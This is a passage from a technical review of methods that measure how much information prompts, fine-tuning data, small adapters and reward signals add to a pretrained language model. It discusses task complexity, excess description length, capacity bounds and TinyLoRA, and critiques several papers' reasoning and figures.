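For each task, the team plotted the best score found at each program length. Prompts generally gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among those of middle length, and adapters among the longest. Returns diminished quickly. With a program of 1.2 million bits, roughly the size of one photograph, Olmo3-32B scored 78.4% on GSM8K, only 6.2 percentage points more than with a program about 1/275 as long. Even longer programs hardly improved the score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that reaching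 the top of the scale may take considerably more information, but it may equally take a better way of finding programs.

The low figures are the strongest evidence in the study. A 4,358-bit program is enough for the model to score 72.2%, so no later discovery can show that the model needed a longer one to reach that score.

### Before and after post-training

The team also compared three versions each of SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B: one with random weights, one at the end of pretraining and one after post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. The best score that any program reached with Olmo3-7B on GSM8K was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% with pretrained weights. On IFEval, the best scores were 26.6% and 68.5%. Meaningless text can easily satisfy a rule such as "do not use commas", which helps explain the 26.6%.

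Pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of 5 × 10⁶ bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and one of 2.5 × 10⁷ bits on IFEval. After post-training, programs longer than about 10⁴ bits brought almost no further gain. The best scores also rose. SmolLM3's went from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes a high score possible and that post-training greatly reduces the information needed to reach it.

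In a footnote, they acknowledge a less interesting explanation for the collapse. Both models were post-trained on data that included training data for GSM8K and IFEval. For SmolLM3, this data consisted of synthetic questions based on GSM8K's training problems, and exercises in following IFEval's rules. If post-training put the task information into the weights, a later elicitor would need to add very little, even if the model had lacked that information before. To separate the two effects, the team repeated the comparison on FLORES and on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, with written explanations. They show the curves but state no figures or conclusion. The collapse on GSM8K and IFEval is therefore weak evidence that post-training only brings out what pretraining supplied.

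The crediting rule depends on the choice of θ, not on where the information came from. If θ is the released SmolLM3, the post-training data doesn't count as help from an elicitor, but if θ is the pretrained model, it does, and it comes to 150 gigabytes before compression.

### When an upper bound looks like a requirement

A long program can be misleading. SmolLM3's score on GSM8K kept rising until the program reached 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or about 6.2 gigabytes, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues write that pretrained models can "require programs of gigabytes" to reach their best performance. But SmolLM3 has 3 × 10⁹ weights at 16 bits each, or 4.8 × 10¹⁰ bits in total, so this program evidently stores the entire fine-tuned model.

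But that model came from training on a dataset of about 3 × 10⁷ bits. A program that stored the data and exactly repeated the training run would produce the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long as one that stored the weights. No data program in the experiment matched the stored model, perhaps because the team tried a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) for the full models than for the data programs. Specifying a different learning rate takes only a few dozen bits, so the gigabytes are very probably a loose upper bound on what SmolLM3 needed.

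The 1.1% for the random networks is likewise only the best score reached by fine-tuning, and it doesn't measure what longer or cleverer programs could do. For example, a program could ignore the random weights and contain a complete copy of the pretrained Olmo3-7B, at about 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits, and it would score as well as that model.

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) based *BitDelta* on the intuition that fine-tuning adds much less information than pretraining. For each weight in a model's main layers, they kept only the sign of the change made by fine-tuning. They stored one magnitude for each weight matrix, then briefly adjusted these magnitudes to bring the outputs closer to those of the fine-tuned model. On GSM8K, the pretrained Llama 2 7B scored 13.57, the fine-tuned chat version 22.74 and the compressed version 20.24. Results were broadly similar across 17 fine-tuned models, with little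 loss on most tests.

Storing one bit per weight instead of the usual 16 would still take 3 × 10⁹ bits for SmolLM3, a hundred times as much as the compressed training set. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make this comparison and then write that one-bit updates "understate" the information added by fine-tuning. But if 3 × 10⁷ bits of data can recreate an update, a description of it that takes 3 × 10⁹ bits overstates its information at least a hundredfold.

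The team tried to shorten their programs by combining two methods. The combined program stored a few batches of examples and numbers that controlled how strongly each batch affected each layer. Extensive experiments showed no clear improvement. They rightly say this may mean that their programs are already close to the shortest possible, or only that this idea did not work.

### The missing complexity of the task

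Nobody has yet measured the model's share for these tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate C(T|θ) but not C(T), because estimating C(T) would require finding the shortest program that solves school word problems without any pretrained model. Instead, they chose tasks that plausibly have a high C(T).

A good standalone program would not fix this, because it would only put an upper bound on C(T), and a claim that the model deserves most of the credit needs a lower bound. To be sure that model A's share is at least 90%, we have to know that no standalone program is shorter than ten times the adapting program we found. Chaitin's theorem illustrates why there is no general method for proving this. Dividing one upper bound by another gives a number that could be too high or too low.

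In the invented example, model A's share was 99%. If a standalone program of 30,000 bits were found for the same task, the share would fall to 33%, although the model had not changed. Such a short program is hard to imagine for GSM8K, because it would have to interpret stories told in English using only 3,750 characters of code. That is good reason to believe the models deserve most of the credit for their 72.2% or 67.6%, but it is a judgement about what short programs can do, not a measurement.

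### Free libraries and the choice of machine

The length of a program depends on what the machine already provides. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use Python and treat all its libraries as part of the machine. A single line of their scripts can therefore call a large body of code for running and training language models, but only that line counts toward the program's length.

Their defence is that task complexity, like Kolmogorov complexity, changes by at most a fixed number of bits when the machine changes, a result known as the invariance theorem. The proof uses a program that makes one machine simulate another. Any program for the second machine can run on the first with this simulator attached, so the fixed number is roughly the simulator's length.

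Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff report that Andrey Kolmogorov expected the length of the shortest program to differ between reasonable machines by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. His example was the text of *War and Peace*. A few hundred bits hardly matter for a novel, but they matter a good deal for a 4,358-bit program, and the code for running a language model is much longer than a few hundred bits.

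The model's share can be sensitive to this choice. Suppose Python had no libraries for language models and writing out the necessary code took 200,000 bits. On the task with a C(T) of 2,000,000 bits, model A's share would fall from 99% to 89%. On the task with a C(T) of 25,000 bits, it would fall from 20% to zero, because the shortest program would no longer use the model.

Something similar happens with the original multiplication test. Because Python can multiply, a line of about forty characters, or 320 bits, can read "47 × 36" and print the product, while the team's baseline script for running a model takes 2,952 bits. Unless another script can run a model in fewer than 320 bits, the shortest program with access to the model will not use it. C(T|θ) then equals C(T), and the model's share is zero even if it multiplies perfectly. This correctly describes what a Python programmer gains from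 the model, but it is an odd answer to whether the model can multiply. It suggests reserving the measure for tasks that are difficult for the chosen machine.

A machine can also have the answer built in. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a machine that is identical to an ordinary one except that a very short program triggers a long one. A Python library that contained the whole adapting program would have the same effect. Vergara-Browne and colleagues concede that their rule permits this, but they did not do it. Their most specialised library, gptzip, performs arithmetic coding with language models and contains nothing about arithmetic problems or French. Readers who compare results from different laboratories would still need to check which libraries each one left out of the program's length.

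### The unbilled search

The length of the final program also leaves out the work of finding it, whether the program is a prompt or an adapter. A small adapter may have been trained on all 395,000 examples, and the programs with the best scores were selected from a sweep over numbers of examples, learning rates and adapter sizes. Leaving out this work is defensible when counting information, because someone who receives a 20,000-bit file can learn at most 20,000 bits from it, however much effort went into writing it. The scores are a little less reliable, because the team chose the best programs by the same scores that it reports, and some of them will have scored well by luck.

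Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose using I(T; θ), the information a model's weights contain about a task, to judge whether to release the weights. They argue that if the weights contain little information about a dangerous task, releasing them does not make the task easier. To show that I(T; θ) is low, a developer would need either a short program that does the task without the model or proof that every program that does the task using the model is long. For most dangerous tasks, the developer will have no such short program, and experiments cannot provide the proof. Experiments can only find a short program that does the task using the model, which would be a reason for concern if the task is hard to do without it.

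## The information a model absorbs from training labels

A program that stores compressed training examples has to include every detail the model could not predict, even those that don't help with later problems. Excess description length (EDL) subtracts an estimate of what stays unpredictable after training. Donoway and colleagues define EDL for supervised fine-tuning, and anyone with an ordinary training log and some held-out examples can compute it.

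### Alice sends Bob the labels

Donoway and colleagues explain the measure with a story. Alice has fine-tuned a language model and wants Bob to have the same one. Sending him the new weights could take billions of bits. But Bob already has everything he needs to repeat the fine-tuning except the labels. He has the original model, the inputs of all the training examples, and the full training recipe, including the optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights), the learning rate and the random seed.

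Alice compresses the first label with her copy of the model, which takes as many bits as the label's surprisal, and Bob decodes it with his. Both then train on that example in exactly the same way, so their copies remain identical, and repeat the process for the next label. As the models improve, the labels take fewer bits to send. By the end, Bob has every label and the same model as Alice. If she trained for several passes over the data, Bob can repeat them without another message.

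The total number of bits Alice sends is the prequential code length, where "prequential" is short for "predictive sequential". For n examples with inputs x and labels y it is

L_preq = −Σ log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where pᵢ₋₁ is the model after training on the first i − 1 examples. In other words, it is the sum of the training losses on the first pass through the data.

Some of those bits describe things that even the finished model can't predict. Its test loss, L_test, is the average number of bits it needs for the label of a fresh example. EDL subtracts that cost for n fresh examples:

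EDL = L_preq − n · L_test.

On a graph of the loss for each successive label, EDL is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the final test loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses almost the same area to estimate how many bits describe a trained model.

### Two short runs

Suppose every label is a yes or a no, and a model starts by giving each answer a probability of 50%. In a made-up example of unlocking, the first four labels take 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 bits, so Alice sends 2 bits in total. The final test loss is 0.25 bits per label. Sending four new labels with the trained model would therefore take 4 × 0.25 = 1 bit, and the EDL is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

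In a hypothetical example of teaching, Alice sends eight labels that take 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 bits, for a total of 6.2 bits. Further passes over the same data reduce the final test loss to 0.1 bits per label. The finished model would therefore still need 0.8 bits for the eight labels, so the EDL is 6.2 − 0.8 = 5.4 bits.

The loss falls by a similar amount in both runs, 0.75 bits in the first and 0.9 in the second, but the EDL is higher in the second because the improvement comes later. The EDL is 1 bit in the first run, which is 1.3 times the fall in loss, and 5.4 bits in the second, which is 6 times the fall. EDL is therefore roughly the size of the improvement multiplied by the number of examples it took to arrive. Four more examples in the unlocking run, at 0.25 bits each, would raise the total Alice sends to 3 bits but leave the EDL at 1 bit.

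If the loss falls throughout training, EDL per example is a lower bound on the total improvement in expected loss, although Donoway and colleagues describe EDL as an upper bound. Under their formula, EDL divided by n is the average loss during the run minus the final loss, which is smaller than the full drop from the initial loss. In the unlocking run, EDL per example is 0.25 bits, while the loss improves by 0.75 bits.

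### What to subtract

Several older measures start from the same running total. Surplus description length, which Whitney and colleagues proposed in 2021, subtracts n times the lowest loss that any setting of the model's weights could reach. If that loss were 0.05 bits in the teaching run, the surplus would be 6.2 − 0.4 = 5.8 bits. Usually nobody knows the lowest possible loss, so Donoway and colleagues use the loss the model reached. This makes EDL computable, but EDL is then also about zero when the model learns nothing, so a small EDL is a sign of unlocking only if performance has clearly improved.

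Researchers have also used code lengths to study what a model represents internally. In probing, they train a small classifier to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's internal activity. In 2020, Voita and Titov proposed scoring the classifier by the code length of the labels, which reflects both how easily it learns the property and its final accuracy. Donoway and colleagues count this work and a 2018 paper by Blier and Ollivier among the precursors of EDL.

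Blier and Ollivier's idea was that a prequential code for the labels also describes the trained model, since Bob ends up with both after decoding it. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) turns this into a theorem. The code's length minus the finished model's loss on the training labels is called the regret, and it is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, relative to the weights that the same algorithm tends to produce on those inputs.

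Unlike regret, EDL counts only information that carries over to new examples. The difference is clearest when there is nothing to learn. Suppose Alice's labels are a hundred coin tosses. Bob can't predict them, so she sends 100 bits. If the model then memorises them over many passes, its loss on the training labels falls to zero and the regret is 100 bits. On fresh coin tosses its loss is still one bit per toss, so its EDL is 100 − 100 = 0.

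Donoway and colleagues state that the expected EDL is zero for random labels like these. That holds if the model starts by giving the labels even odds and still does so for new inputs after training. But a model that has memorised coin tosses is often overconfident about the next one, and if its test loss rose to 1.5 bits, the EDL would be −50. Their proof that expected EDL can't be negative assumes that no training step makes predictions on new data worse on average. The usual way to come close to meeting this assumption is to stop training before the model overfits.

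### One label and many possible rules

A single example can sometimes unlock a capability, which seems strange if a yes-or-no label carries one bit. Donoway and colleagues imagine a learner choosing among m equally likely rules. If only one rule fits an example, the learner's uncertainty drops from log₂ m bits to zero. They add that the mutual information between the label and the rule can be as large as log₂ m, even when the label's entropy is small.

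That last statement is wrong. Mutual information is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another on average. For a label Y and a rule h it is

I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h),

the entropy of the label minus whatever entropy it still has for someone who knows the rule. The subtracted term can't be negative, so the mutual information can't exceed H(Y). On average, a yes-or-no label reveals at most one bit about the rule.

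A single unlikely label can supply more than one bit. Take eight equally likely rules and a question to which one rule gives the answer yes and the other seven give no. The learner assigns yes a probability of 1/8. If the label is yes, the learner has identified the rule and gained three bits, all of which Alice supplied, because the label's surprisal was also three bits. If the label is no, seven rules remain and the learner has gained only 0.19 bits. The average gain is (1/8 × 3) + (7/8 × 0.19), or about 0.54 bits, which is the entropy of the label. If the rules had split evenly, either label would have supplied one bit and left four rules.

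The formal version of the argument has a related fault. It assumes that exactly one rule fits the observed label and that every possible label fits the same number of rules. Both can be true only if there are as many labels as rules, in which case the label's entropy is also log₂ m. The proposition also caps what one example can add to EDL at the logarithm of the number of labels. With two labels the cap is one bit, but the unlikely yes adds three. An appendix to the paper gives a better account, in which an example adds the number of bits used to send its label, minus the number still needed to send it with the finished model.

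The explanation of why a capability can be unlocked with little information still holds, because the few bits that pick out a rule improve the model's predictions on every later question. Across a thousand questions, this can reduce the total surprisal of the labels by hundreds of bits. Labels are also often longer than a yes or no, and a written answer of a few dozen tokens can easily have a surprisal of tens of bits.

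### Many facts, and a format

Other tasks consist of many separate facts, and one example can't cover them. Donoway and colleagues model such a task as K concepts. Each example shows one of them at random, and seeing a concept once reduces the cost of later labels on it by Δ bits. After n examples the expected EDL is about

KΔ [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)].

With 100 concepts worth 4 bits each, the EDL is about 1.9 bits after 10 examples, 214 bits after 179 and 400 bits after 1,000. The EDL per example is 0.19, 1.19 and 0.40 bits respectively, with a peak at 179 examples. This per-example value rises while new concepts are still appearing and falls once most examples repeat what the model has already seen.

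After ten examples, EDL is only 1.9 bits, although Alice has sent about 38 bits and Bob's model has learned nine or ten concepts it can use later. EDL is so low because those concepts come up in fewer than one in ten fresh questions, and the formula covers only ten fresh questions. With a small training set, EDL can therefore understate what the elicitor supplied by a factor of about twenty.

Knowledge that applies to few inputs also adds little to EDL. A rule that saves 5 bits on one input in a thousand lowers the average loss by only 0.005 bits per example. EDL can therefore be low even when the model has learned something dangerous from the labels, such as how to answer a rare request for help with a weapon.

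Format causes a different problem. In the paper's simplified model, the losses due to format and to substance each fall linearly as training examples are added. Suppose format accounts for 3 bits of loss, which the model removes over 10 examples, and substance for 2 bits, which it removes over 1,000. EDL per example rises to about 1.5 bits at the tenth example, falls to about 0.25 near the 120th, and rises again to 1.0 at the thousandth before declining for good. Format contributes only 15 of the 1,015 bits of total EDL at the thousandth example. But an experimenter who tried training sets of 10, 30 and 100 examples would see a falling curve and might mistake a long process of teaching for unlocking.

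### Falling and rising curves

These models lead to a test that uses more than the total. The experimenter fine-tunes the same model on training sets of increasing size and computes the EDL per example, or per label token, for each set. The two short runs illustrate the prediction if we assume that the loss on fresh examples at each point equals the loss on the next label, and that the unlocked model's loss stays at 0.25 bits.

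| Labels sent | EDL per example, unlocking (bits) | EDL per example, teaching (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.68 |

When training unlocks a capability the model already has, most of the improvement comes from the first examples. When training teaches a capability the model lacks, early examples hardly help on new questions, and each additional example helps more until the model has learned the parts it needs.

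Donoway and colleagues, whose companion paper is *Bits That Count*, summarise experiments that support this. The models were Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. As the training set grew, EDL per token fell steadily when training unlocked a capability and rose at first when training taught one. Unlocking took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance.

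The pattern holds across three families of models, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one of them. The classification of tasks could still be circular if the experimenters decided which ones were cases of unlocking by looking at how quickly the models learned them. The most valuable experiment therefore changed what a model knew beforehand. The researchers took a task that a model had to be taught and first trained the model on a skill the task requires, in their example multiplication written with the operator sign. When they then measured EDL on the target task, the curve had changed from the teaching shape to the unlocking shape, and the information needed had dropped by a factor of about 10 to 100.

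Prior training can explain the change, but the target task's difficulty can't, because the task was the same before and after. The model's new knowledge of multiplication is a less certain explanation, since practicing multiplication also gives a model practice with digits and short numerical answers. The natural comparison is an equal amount of practice in subtraction, which should help much less if knowing multiplication is what matters.

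The drop also doesn't mean that the capability took less information overall, because the bits supplied by pre-teaching went into the weights before the count began. The same capability can therefore count as taught or unlocked depending on when the count starts.

In another control, the researchers randomly shuffled the answers among the questions, and EDL fell to nearly zero. Training on the shuffled data takes just as much computation, so EDL evidently doesn't measure computational effort. Shuffling preserves the format of the answers and how often each one occurs, so a model could still learn those things from the shuffled set. EDL was nearly zero anyway, which suggests that little of the original figure came from them. We can't tell from this control whether the rest of the information was new to the model or only a cue, since shuffling destroys both.

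Very small counts, such as the few bits from one example in *Bits That Count*, need some caution. Donoway and colleagues point out that a computed EDL is an estimate that varies with the examples drawn and their order, and they recommend reporting its uncertainty. This uncertainty is largest relative to the total when there are few examples. With large training sets, even a small error in the test loss can matter, because the formula multiplies it by n. With 10,000 examples, an error of 0.01 bits in the test loss changes the EDL by 100 bits.

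### Bits per trainable parameter

The same experiments compared LoRA adapters with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. A small adapter matches full fine-tuning up to some point, then falls behind. Donoway and colleagues locate this point by dividing the EDL by the number of trainable parameters. Adapters fell behind at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter in unlocking and at more than 1 bit per parameter in teaching. For an adapter with a million parameters, that is 10,000 to 100,000 bits in unlocking and more than a million in teaching. They call the difference roughly a hundredfold, though the closest values, 0.1 and 1, differ only tenfold. An earlier study, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, had related performance to the number of trained parameters alone.

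They interpret the thresholds as limits on capacity, with performance suffering when a task requires more information than the adapter can store. A direct measurement of storage makes this interpretation plausible for teaching but not for unlocking. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters to memorise sequences of random tokens, which have no pattern and so can only be predicted better by storing them. On a small model with 2.2 million weights, the adapters held 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. The thinnest adapters on Qwen2.5, one of the model families in the EDL experiments, held 2.0 to 2.5.

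A teaching threshold somewhat above 1 bit per parameter is close to these figures, and an adapter may also use some of its storage for details that don't carry over to new examples. But the unlocking threshold is at least twenty times lower than the smallest figure, so an adapter that falls behind at 0.1 bits per parameter has not run out of storage.

The thresholds may differ mainly because the EDLs differ. Suppose any adapter with fewer than 100,000 parameters is too crude to steer the model well, whatever the task. If unlocking involves 5,000 bits and teaching 200,000, the thresholds are 0.05 and 2 bits per parameter, even though adapters fail at the same size in both cases and for reasons unrelated to storage. These numbers are invented, but they show that a gap between the thresholds isn't independent evidence of two kinds of learning. Donoway and colleagues say that the theoretical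 basis of the thresholds is an open question.

The thresholds could still help predict when an adapter will underperform, which is how *Bits That Count* uses them, but they probably need adjusting for the adapter's position in the network. On the smaller Qwen2.5 model, Tan and colleagues found that adapters on the layers that process each token separately held 2.27 bits per parameter. Adapters of about the same size on the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, held 0.53.

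### What Alice does not pay for

EDL counts only the information in the labels. Bob already has the inputs, so EDL does not count anything the elicitor writes into them. Suppose the elicitor puts the full method for long multiplication at the top of every question. A model that could not multiply before may now predict the answers well from the first label. The EDL will then be close to zero, although the method provided most of the help. A count of program length would include the prompt. To apply the crediting rule with EDL, one has to keep instructions out of the inputs or add their code length to the EDL.

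The choice of inputs can also carry information. Suppose there are eight questions, each with the answer yes under a different one of the eight rules. If Bob knows that Alice always picks the question whose answer is yes, he can identify the rule from the question alone. He already knows the label, so sending it takes no bits, and the input has carried all three bits. The theory behind EDL avoids this by assuming that examples are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. An elicitor who hand-picks a single revealing example breaks that assumption, and unlocking appears to need the least information when it uses a single example.

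Worked solutions can cause a similar undercount when an experimenter scores only the tokens of the final answer. If the training text contains a full solution before the answer, the model's prediction of the answer is conditioned on that solution. The answer may then take almost no bits, while the count omits the steps that taught the model the method. The experimenter then has to score the steps too, which also counts some of the format that answer-only scoring was meant to exclude.

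The training recipe is also a free choice, and it affects the EDL. If a lower learning rate made the unlocking run ten times longer, with ten labels at each of the four losses, Alice would send 20 bits, and encoding the same labels with the finished model would take 40 × 0.25 = 10 bits. The EDL would be 10 bits instead of 1, more than in the teaching run, though the model and the task had not changed. Batch size also affects the EDL, because Alice must encode every label in a batch before the model learns from any of them. If she sent all four labels in one batch and training still ended at 0.25 bits per label, she would send 4 bits and the EDL would be 3.

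Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence on the training procedure as an advantage, because some procedures extract information from data more efficiently than others. It is a drawback when assigning credit, because an inefficient procedure makes the elicitor's contribution look bigger. The researchers advise using the same procedure throughout a comparison. That is necessary, but a learning rate that suits one model may be far too low for another. Comparing each model under the best procedure found for it would be fairer but would take more computation. Alice and Bob could also retrain on all the labels so far before sending each new one, which would often reduce the number of bits needed for later labels. This takes so much computation that *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* approximates it by working in blocks of examples.

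Even a well-measured EDL reflects prediction rather than understanding, as Donoway and colleagues emphasise. A model can improve its predictions by grasping a method or by exploiting some regularity in the data, and the EDL may be the same in both cases. EDL also does not track accuracy exactly. If a model raises the probability of the right answer from 51% to 99%, the number of bits needed to encode the label falls from 0.97 to 0.01, but a test that marks only the model's most probable answer scores it as correct both times.

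Finally, the derivation of EDL requires Alice to have labels to send. In reinforcement learning she has no correct answers, only rewards for the model's own attempts, and Donoway and colleagues leave extending EDL to that case for later work.

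## How much a small update, a trained prompt or a reward can carry

A cruder method than EDL is to count how many bits the numbers changed by training can hold. It works for every kind of training, including reinforcement learning, because the elicitor's examples, rewards and settings, however many there were, affect the finished model only through those numbers.

### The capacity bound

Suppose training may change only ten of a model's weights, at 16 bits each. Those ten weights have 2¹⁶⁰ possible settings, so training can produce at most 2¹⁶⁰ different models, and 160 bits are enough to say which one it produced. For k adjustable numbers of b bits each,

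information added ≤ k × b + F bits,

where F is the code length of the choices that fixed the form of the change, such as which ten weights to adjust. This is the capacity bound. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give the reason: the changes to the weights contain everything needed to rebuild the tuned model from the original.

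The amount of information an update can carry depends as much on the number of bits per weight as on the number of weights. A single number with unlimited digits could encode a library, so knowing that only one parameter was trained is of little use until we also know its precision.

F can also be larger than it looks, because it must identify which weights were changed. If the elicitor picks the ten weights at random, F needs only the random number generator's seed, perhaps 32 bits. If the elicitor picks them deliberately from 8 billion, each position takes about 33 bits, twice as many as the value stored there. In an extreme case, *How fine can fine-tuning be?* (Radiya-Dixit, 2020) fine-tuned the language model BERT just by setting some of its weights to zero, so all the information is in the choice of weights. Choosing 1,000 weights out of a million takes about 11,400 bits.

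An elicitor could also hide the help in F, much as it could hide an adapting program in a Python library. For example, a switch that turns on a large adapter trained on multiplication holds only one bit, but it works only if F already includes the adapter.

As with program length, the count excludes the work of finding the change, even if that work involves a much larger adapter. Zhu and colleagues first trained a large adapter for Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning. They then trained a much smaller adapter to imitate it and rounded each of the small adapter's numbers to one of five levels, so each number takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits. The small adapter kept 84–97% of the large one's accuracy, though it compressed to about 1/15,000 of the size.

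Zhu and colleagues use the small size to show that a gain will carry over to new problems, since a small update has little room for memorised answers. The main term of their guarantee is a penalty of

√(C ln 2 / 2m),

where C is the size of the update in bits and m is the number of training problems. With 5,000 bits and 450,000 problems, the penalty is about 6 percentage points, and smaller terms bring it to about 7. Accuracy on new problems of the same kind is then very unlikely to fall more than 7 points below accuracy on the training problems.

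Capacity, like program length, is only an upper limit on the information supplied. Donoway and colleagues note that training rarely comes close to filling a parameter's nominal 16 or 32 bits. Full fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion weights has a capacity of more than 10¹¹ bits, even if the training data conveyed nothing except "digits only". The bound is therefore informative only when the changed part is small.

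### A few weights chosen at random

The 2025 conference paper *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* applied this idea by training only a few randomly chosen parameters and measuring how much of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one this recovered. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits and 10,000 hold 160,000.

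A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, fits the relationship between the number of parameters and the recovered share of the gap. The reported figures make sense only if the curve runs over the logarithm of the number of parameters, n:

share recovered = 1 / (1 + (n₀/n)ˢ),

where n₀ is the number that recovers half and s sets the steepness. If 100 parameters recover half and 10,000 recover 95%, then s is about 0.64 and recovering 99% takes about 130,000. The first half of the improvement is very cheap, and the last few per cent are expensive.

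The same pattern appeared across types of task, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models. Randomly chosen parameters are unlikely to be the best ones to train, so the figures are upper bounds, as the study describes them. How significant the percentages are also depends on the size of the gap. Recovering half of the gap with 1,600 bits is remarkable if the gap is 40 points, but not if it is 2 points.

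The study suggests this relationship might help distinguish unlocking a capability from teaching one. Presumably, a capability the model lacks would need more parameters to reach the same share of the gap. But the capacity bound can't establish that on its own, because a failure with 100 parameters may mean only that those 100 were in the wrong places.

### Thirteen numbers

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) went further with a method called TinyLoRA. For a model with 8 billion weights, an ordinary LoRA adapter has at least about 3 million trainable numbers, whereas TinyLoRA can work with as few as one.

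It begins with a standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which each of the model's weight matrices has its strongest effects. TinyLoRA keeps the top two directions and prepares several fixed random ways of mixing them. Training decides only how much of each mixture to add:

W′ = W + U S (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …) Vᵀ.

Here W is the original matrix, and U, S and V come from its decomposition. The P matrices are the random mixtures, and the v's are the trained numbers. Several weight matrices can share the same v's. Qwen2.5-7B has 196 such matrices, so with 13 trained numbers in total, each number controls about fifteen matrices. The other terms come from the model's own weights and a random seed, so they contain no information about mathematics from the elicitor.

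Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. An attempt earned a reward if its final answer exactly matched the correct one. Accuracy on separate test problems rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained numbers and to 95% with 120. At 16 bits each, 13 numbers take 208 bits, the same as 26 characters of plain text. Training a single 16-bit number raised accuracy by 4 percentage points.

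Supervised training on worked solutions was much less effective with the same adapters. It reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it worked best with at least a million.

During reinforcement learning, the model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes through the data, for a total of 90,000 attempts. Each attempt received a reward of right or wrong, so the rewards contained at most 90,000 bits. The finished adapter could store at most 208 of those bits, fewer than one in 400.

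For assigning credit, the bits kept in the update matter more than the bits read from rewards, because anyone who has the 13 numbers can reproduce the result without any rewards. They would also need the TinyLoRA code, which would probably take thousands of bits in Python, far more than the numbers.

The true amount may be lower than 208 bits. If the 13 numbers still worked after the rounding that Zhu and colleagues used, they would take only about 30 bits. Morris and colleagues found that 32-bit numbers worked better than 16-bit ones, even when the total number of bits was the same. But this may be because coarse rounding can erase small adjustments during training, and they could perhaps have rounded the numbers after training instead.

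Other models were less responsive. Llama needed about 500 trained numbers, or 8,000 bits, to reach 85%, and barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen generally needed about a tenth as many as Llama for the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The crediting rule would still credit Qwen with what it learned from them, but if it had memorised particular problems, the credit would be for a narrower capability than mathematical reasoning. Larger models also needed fewer trained numbers than smaller ones to approach their best scores. All these experiments used mathematics, and Morris and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to other fields.

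### How much of the gain was set-up?

Another table in the same paper gives a different starting score for a model with the same label. In that table, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct starts at 88.2% on GSM8K and reaches 91.8% with 13 trained numbers and 91.7% with full fine-tuning. The gain from 13 numbers is therefore 3.6 points, compared with 15 in the main experiment.

For the results in the table, Morris and colleagues trained on 8,523 harder problems and used a different prompt template. They also took the starting scores from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on base models, which have not had the usual training to follow instructions. The 88.2% may therefore be the base model's score, which would make the discrepancy harder to explain, because instruction training should not make a model 12 points worse at school arithmetic. The 76% probably depends partly on how the experimenters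 posed the questions and marked the answers.

The smaller Qwen2.5-3B shows the same problem: it scored lower after training in one set-up than before training in another. The table lists it at 76% before training. In a separate experiment, Morris and colleagues report that a tiny adapter raised its score by more than 10 points, to 70%.

Up to 12 of the 15 points could therefore come from format or set-up. For example, the marking program might have missed correct answers because of where the model put them, or the prompt might have made the model less likely to work through the problem. To find out, one would have to run the untrained model with several prompts and a more forgiving marking program, and then measure how much the 13 numbers add. Training with rewards unrelated to correctness would be another check, since those rewards contain no information about which calculations are right.

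Harder tests leave more room for improvement. Across six sets of mathematics problems, the average score was 40.3% before training, 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and 55.2% with full fine-tuning, so the 13 numbers achieved about two-thirds of the full gain. Punctuation is less likely to explain a 10-point average gain, but these starting scores also come from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, so the same doubt applies. Some of the tests are also small. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 3.3% to 16% is a difference of about four problems.

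Morris and colleagues think that the model may already have the knowledge and need only a change of style, particularly towards longer answers. Length is hard to classify as either format or capability, because a longer answer gives the model room to work out intermediate steps. A bit that only makes answers longer can therefore improve the model's mathematics without containing any mathematics.

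The 208-bit limit holds regardless of what those bits changed. If the adapter mostly fixed the format, the elicitor supplied even less information about mathematics, and more of the credit belongs to the model. It is unclear whether the model learned to reason during those 90,000 attempts, as the paper's title suggests, or could already do so.

### At most one bit per attempt

A reward of right or wrong can carry one bit at most, and it carries a full bit only when the two outcomes are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the reward is

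h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

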